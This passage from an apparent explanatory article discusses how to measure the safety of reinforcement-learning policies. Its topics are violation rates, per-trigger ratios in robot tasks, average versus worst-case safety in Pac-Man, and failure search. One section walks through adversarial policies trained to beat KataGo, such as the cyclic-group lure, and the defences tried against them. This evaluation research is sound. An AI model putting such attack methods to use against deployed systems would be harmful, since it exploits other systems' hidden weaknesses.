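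Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, used a measure of this kind, the highest share of unsafe steps in any 1,000 consecutive steps, in a driving simulation where traffic behaviour kept changing. A second measure averaged the violation rate over the 1,000 steps after each change.

| Method | Highest rate over 1,000 steps | Average rate over the 1,000 steps after a change |
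|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 8.4% | 6.9% |
| Adjusted reward | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| Shield | 3.4% | 5.1% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.4% |

The shield alone has the lowest peak, and the combination has the lowest average after a change. However, these figures are inconsistent. Every stretch in the second column is 1,000 steps long, so its rate can't exceed the peak, which is the highest rate over any 1,000 steps of the same run. But the average is above the peak for the adjusted reward and the shield. The two columns may come from different data, or the calculation may differ from the published definitions. Either way, the figures are weak evidence that the best method depends on the measure.

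### Opportunities to break a rule

A policy can also avoid violations by never reaching the situations where a rule applies. A robot that stalls before picking up a cup can't drop it, spill it or put it down too close to the edge. It passes all three checks, just like a robot that carries the cup perfectly.

*SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing the number of times a safety rule is violated by the number of times it is triggered. A rule might be triggered, for example, when the robot grips or releases an object. The paper also measures *coverage*, the share of the rules triggered in a human demonstration of the task that the robot also triggers in its own attempt. If coverage is low, a robot with no violations may have done very little of the task.

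Seven robot policies were tested in two simulated settings, a kitchen and a tabletop, with 50 attempts at each task. At the same level of task complexity, failed attempts in the kitchen triggered fewer different rules than successful ones but triggered rules more often in total, because failing robots kept gripping again and bumping into things. So a failing robot can be very active and still leave much of the task untested. Failed attempts also had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per trigger as successful ones, depending on the policy.

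Longer tasks are less safe partly because they contain more opportunities for a violation. In the kitchen, the share of attempts with a violation rose from 12% for the simplest tasks to 60% for the longest. Violations per trigger rose less steeply, from about 0.03 to 0.075, so the robots also handled each risky moment less reliably in longer tasks.

Better training can make risky moments less frequent without making the policy safer, on average, when they occur. Huang and colleagues compared three ways of training the same robot model, which produced success rates from 18% to 55%. The number of violations per rule trigger stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. The most successful version had 26% fewer periods of violation than the least successful one, but it also triggered the rules 26% less often.

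The link between skill and safety also differed between the two settings. On the tabletop, the more successful policies had fewer violations per trigger (correlation −0.99). In the kitchen, they tended to have more (correlation +0.66), though with only five policies this could easily be chance. The positive link between reward and safety in the Atari games therefore may not hold elsewhere.

A policy can distort a ratio that divides by opportunities, because it can influence how many opportunities it has. A robot that needlessly picks up a cup and puts it down 50 times without dropping it will improve its ratio. For collisions, the trigger is an unintended contact, so a robot gets no direct credit for bumping into fewer things. The ratio measures how well a policy handles risky moments, while the safe fraction also depends on how many risky moments it gets into.

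### When one violation is already too many

For some violations, only the first one matters. If a robot injures someone, its operator will probably stop it, so the number of injuries it would have caused later that day is irrelevant. A yes-or-no verdict on each game fits this case. With an average count, a policy could make more games unsafe and still improve its average by having fewer repeat violations in games that were already unsafe.

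Labeling an episode safe or unsafe also requires fewer decisions than counting its violations. To count them, an evaluator must decide when one violation ends and the next begins. A formula such as "the gripper never touches the stove" becomes false at the first touch and stays false, so Huang and colleagues had to give each rule a recovery condition that resets the check. If the gripper touches the stove, lifts off for a tenth of a second and touches it again, the recovery condition determines whether that counts as one violation or two, but the episode is unsafe either way.

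Combining violations of different severity takes even more judgement, because someone has to decide how many light bumps equal one broken glass. The ranking of the policies may depend on that decision.

Averages can also take many more games to measure precisely. Suppose policies A and B behave in the long run as they did in their 100 games. With another 100 games each, the standard error of the average number of violations per game would be 0.03 for A but 0.10 for B, which is as large as B's average. Measuring B's average as precisely as A's would take about 11 times as many games.

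Recording only whether an episode stayed safe may lose less information in practice than these examples suggest. Huang and colleagues ranked their policies by the share of rule checks that ended in a violation, counting each rule at most once per attempt, and also by violations per trigger. Both measures gave the same ranking in each of the two settings, even though robots that broke the collision rule in the kitchen typically broke it three or four times in the same attempt. Repeats change a ranking only if some policies repeat their violations much more than others, as B does.

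## Opponents, starting positions and worst cases

Every measure so far, from the safe fraction to violations per trigger, depends on which games the evaluator plays. Let *x* stand for one set of conditions, meaning a layout, a starting position and a rule for how the opponents move. The policy has some probability S(x) of staying safe under those conditions. If the evaluator plays condition *x* with probability P(x), the safe fraction estimates

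average safety = the sum of P(x) × S(x) over all *x*.

A different choice of P gives a different score for exactly the same policy.

### One chasing ghost

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues tested this in the small Pac-Man maze by replacing one of the four random ghosts with the directional ghost, which usually chases Pac-Man. Their best search won 85% of games and lost 15% against the four random ghosts, but won 33% and lost 66% after the replacement.

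The table shows all five players. The loss rates come from the published scores, by the same calculation as in the section on winning.

| Player | Safe fraction, four random ghosts | Safe fraction, one chasing | Losses per 1,000 steps, four random ghosts | Losses per 1,000 steps, one chasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 41% | 15% | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| Search with selection advice | 46% | 18% | 3.0 | 7.3 |
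| Search with simulation advice | 71% | 30% | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| Search with both | 85% | 34% | 1.3 | 6.2 |
| Human players | 44% | 24% | 7.9 | 13.3 |

The chasing ghost made the best search lose almost five times as often per step, and the humans 1.7 times as often. The search's lead over the humans in the share of safe games fell from 41 percentage points to 10, and a 10-point lead could be chance if each figure comes from 100 games.

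The way the search evaluates new positions may explain why its performance suffered most. It samples almost uniformly from the continuations in which no ghost catches Pac-Man, so it gives little weight to the ghosts' tendency to chase. This method suits random ghosts much better than chasing ones. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

Chakraborty and colleagues trained and tested their safety network only with random ghosts, so its 58% result doesn't measure how it would do against a chasing ghost.

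### One maze or a thousand lakes

The Pac-Man networks also played in a single maze, so their scores don't show how well they would play in another. The Frozen Lake test covered 1,000 random layouts, but Chakraborty and colleagues published only the averages. The layouts certainly differ in difficulty, since the best policy's average is 93%, compared with 82.7% on the one layout for which they give an exact figure.

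Two policies can have the same average safety but very different worst cases. Suppose there are 1,000 lakes, and policy A stays safe in 93.2% of games on each one. Policy B stays safe in 98% of games on 950 lakes and in 2% on the other 50. Its average is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 2%, which is also 93.2%.

The two policies are equally safe for a robot that crosses a new random lake every day. But if the robot will work on one lake for a year, policy B carries a 1-in-20 chance that the robot will fall in on almost every crossing.

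An evaluator who tests policy B on one random lake has a 95% chance of missing the problem, however many games they play there. With ten lakes the chance is still 60%, and it takes 59 lakes to bring it below 5%. Playing 100 games on each of 1,000 lakes would expose the bad ones, provided the evaluator checks each lake's scores separately.

The lowest score is partly luck, as with the worst training seed. If policy A played 100 games on each of 1,000 lakes, its score on the worst lake would typically be about 84%, so luck alone could not produce a score of 2%.

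### Surviving every possible move

The safe fraction measures *average-case* safety, because it weights each ghost move by how often it happens. *Worst-case* safety requires Pac-Man to survive whatever the ghosts do, which is the same as safety with certainty.

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues write the worst-case condition as a chain of alternating choices. Pac-Man's first move is safe for *H* steps if

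for every ghost reply, there is a Pac-Man move such that, for every ghost reply, there is a Pac-Man move … such that no ghost touches Pac-Man within *H* steps.

In one of their examples, Pac-Man goes left and stays safe because a nearby ghost happens to go up. Going left still fails the worst-case test, because the ghost could have caught Pac-Man by moving differently. The worst-case calculation gets harder with each alternation between Pac-Man's moves and the ghost's, so their selection advice covers only 3 steps.

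Pac-Man always has a safe move if there is only one ghost and no dead ends, so checking one step ahead is enough to keep him safe forever. It isn't enough with two ghosts, because they can enter a corridor from opposite ends while he is inside. They are then certain to catch him, since ghosts can't reverse.

Random ghosts set such traps only by accident. If a trap needs ten particular choices at junctions with two options each, random ghosts will make all ten about once in 1,000 attempts, while ghosts that work together could make them every time. If they can force a trap from the starting position within 300 steps, every policy has a worst-case safety of zero, so the measure can't be used to distinguish good policies from bad ones.

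A more practical test is to try several kinds of opponent and report the lowest score. The best search would score 34% on this test. That figure covers only the opponents tried, so a ghost that chases more cleverly could lower it.

### High scores and hidden weaknesses

Go gives the clearest evidence that a policy can beat ordinary opponents and still have a weakness that a specialist can exploit. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a free Go program, combines a neural network with tree search. If losing is the violation, KataGo's safe fraction is the share of games it doesn't lose.

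In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program purely to beat KataGo. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early. The researchers added a rule against such passes, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new attacker, which lured KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and captured the group. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning often stayed above 99% until a move or so before the capture.

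This "cyclic" attacker won 97% of games against a version of KataGo that the researchers judged much stronger than any human. Amateurs could beat the attacker. An evaluator who tested KataGo against champions would never have met an opponent like this. The researchers knew of no earlier use of the weakness, although many people had been playing KataGo since 2019.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the network beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games without search, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same network, even when the network used search.

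*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: more training on cyclic positions, nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns training, and a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. The table combines these results with the earlier ones and a figure from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the researchers' organisation, FAR.AI. "Visits" are rounds of search per move.

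| Go program | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original cyclic | No search | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
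| KataGo, May 2024 | Another new cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Newly trained "atari" attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Newly trained "atari" attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In each of the nine rounds, the new defender quickly learned to beat the previous attacker in over 95% of games. That score is little evidence of how well the defender will do against the next attacker, which can train against the finished defence.

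More search usually helps the defender, and the "atari" attacker almost stopped winning when its opponent searched eight times as much. New attackers don't always reveal new weaknesses. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer pointed out that the "atari" and vision-transformer attacks still target cyclic groups. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, but in their experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

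KataGo's results depend on the starting position too. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, while Shin had five hours. The deciding game was a quiet contest over territory, so Shin probably didn't use a cyclic attack. Three games are too few to estimate a win rate, and they aren't direct evidence about games with an even start.

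### Searching for failures

An evaluator can search for failures deliberately even when there is no opponent. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) did this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* by choosing the starting conditions. They distinguish *failure search*, which is finding any failure as quickly as possible, from *risk estimation*, which is measuring how often the policy fails when conditions arise at their natural rate.

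Their search uses a network that predicts the chance of failure from each starting condition. A good policy fails too rarely to provide enough training data for this network, so they used records from earlier in the policy's training, when it failed more often. The search draws many random starts, picks the one with the highest predicted risk, runs the policy from there, and repeats until the policy fails. The search can miss failures that look nothing like the policy's earlier ones.

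| Task | Failure | Episodes to find one, random starts | Episodes to find one, chosen starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | Car hits a wall | 1,000 | 5 |
| Simulated humanoid | Body falls over | 110,000 | 33 |

These are medians over five policies for each task. The researchers trained the humanoid for 300,000 episodes, so an evaluator could easily have run tens of thousands of random tests and reported a perfect score.

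Under natural conditions, the humanoid falls about once in 110,000 episodes, even though it failed in one of the 33 episodes chosen by the search, or 3%. That share depends on how well the search picks its targets, so a better search makes the same policy look worse.

Suppose 1% of starting positions are dangerous and lead to a violation 20% of the time, while the rest lead to one 0.1% of the time. The true violation probability is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.3%. If a tester starts half the games from dangerous positions, about 10% of games will contain a violation.

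The importance weights described earlier can correct this. Dangerous starts are 50 times as common in the test as in normal play, and ordinary starts are about half as common, so each violation counts as 1/50 if it came from a dangerous start and 1.98 if it came from an ordinary one. The weighted average is again 0.3%. Uesato and colleagues show that the estimate is most precise when each start is chosen in proportion to its natural probability times the square root of its failure probability. In this example, one game in eight would begin from a dangerous position.

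The correction works only if the tester knows how common each condition is and every start that can lead to a failure has some chance of being selected. The KataGo attacks don't meet the first requirement, because nobody knows what share of future opponents will use them. One attacker's 97% win rate therefore can't be converted into a general failure probability for KataGo. It does show that, against its worst opponent, that version of KataGo avoids losing in at most about 3% of games. A search that finds no successful attack doesn't set a minimum for worst-case safety, because a better search might find one.

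*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) shows how much the result depends on the method used to search for failures. It looks for chess move sequences that lead a neural network to predict an illegal move. Stronger attacks reached high success rates within fewer moves, but one that targeted the network's internal representation of the board was ineffective.

*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar experiment outside games, on a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Extra training against a learned attacker cut that attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%. A newly trained attacker then found a different weak spot. Accuracy on ordinary data fell only from about 96% to 94.5%, so someone measuring accuracy alone would have missed both the weakness and the improvement.

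### When the average is the right number

The average is still a useful measure. If the ghosts move at random, the best search has an 85% chance of a safe game, and it doesn't matter what perfectly coordinated ghosts could do. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, a company's decision whether to release a self-driving car depends on the probability of a crash per mile, which is an average over ordinary driving. The researchers search for failures largely to estimate this average with fewer tests.

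Preparing for the worst case can also cost something in ordinary use. Suppose policy A is safe in 99% of games against ordinary opponents and never against a skilled attacker, while policy B is safe in 95% and 60%. If a share *q* of opponents are attackers, the two are equally safe when

0.99 × (1 − q) = 0.95 × (1 − q) + 0.60 × q,

which gives *q* = 6.25%. Below that, policy A is safer on average.

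So the disagreement is mostly about whether the test conditions will match the conditions of use and keep matching them. People can learn where a policy is weak, unlike a hazard such as slippery ice. After Wang and colleagues published their attack, human players learned to carry it out without a computer's help and beat several other Go programs with it. Where opponents can learn and have a reason to attack, *q* will probably rise once a weakness becomes known, and an average measured before then will be too optimistic.

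If the mix of conditions is unknown, a separate score for each condition is more useful than one average. The best Pac-Man search was safe in 85% of games against four random ghosts and in 34% with one chasing. Its expected safe fraction for any mixture of these two kinds of game lies between those figures, and readers who know their mixture can calculate it.

### What to disclose

Along with the horizon and the number of games, anyone who publishes a safe fraction should state:

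- how many opponents there were, exactly how they moved, and whether the policy had trained against them or used a model of them
- how the layouts and starting positions were chosen, and whether any came up in training
- the number of games and the score for each kind of opponent and each layout, or at least the spread across layouts if there are too many to list
- how much search or thinking time the policy had per move
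- the results of any deliberate search for failures, kept apart from the safe fraction, with the computing it used and whether the attacker could train against the final version of the policy

In one 9 × 21 maze, the best Pac-Man search stayed safe for up to 300 steps in 34 of 100 games against three random ghosts and one that chases 90% of the time, and in 85 of 100 games against four random ghosts. The tests did not include a search for harder opponents.
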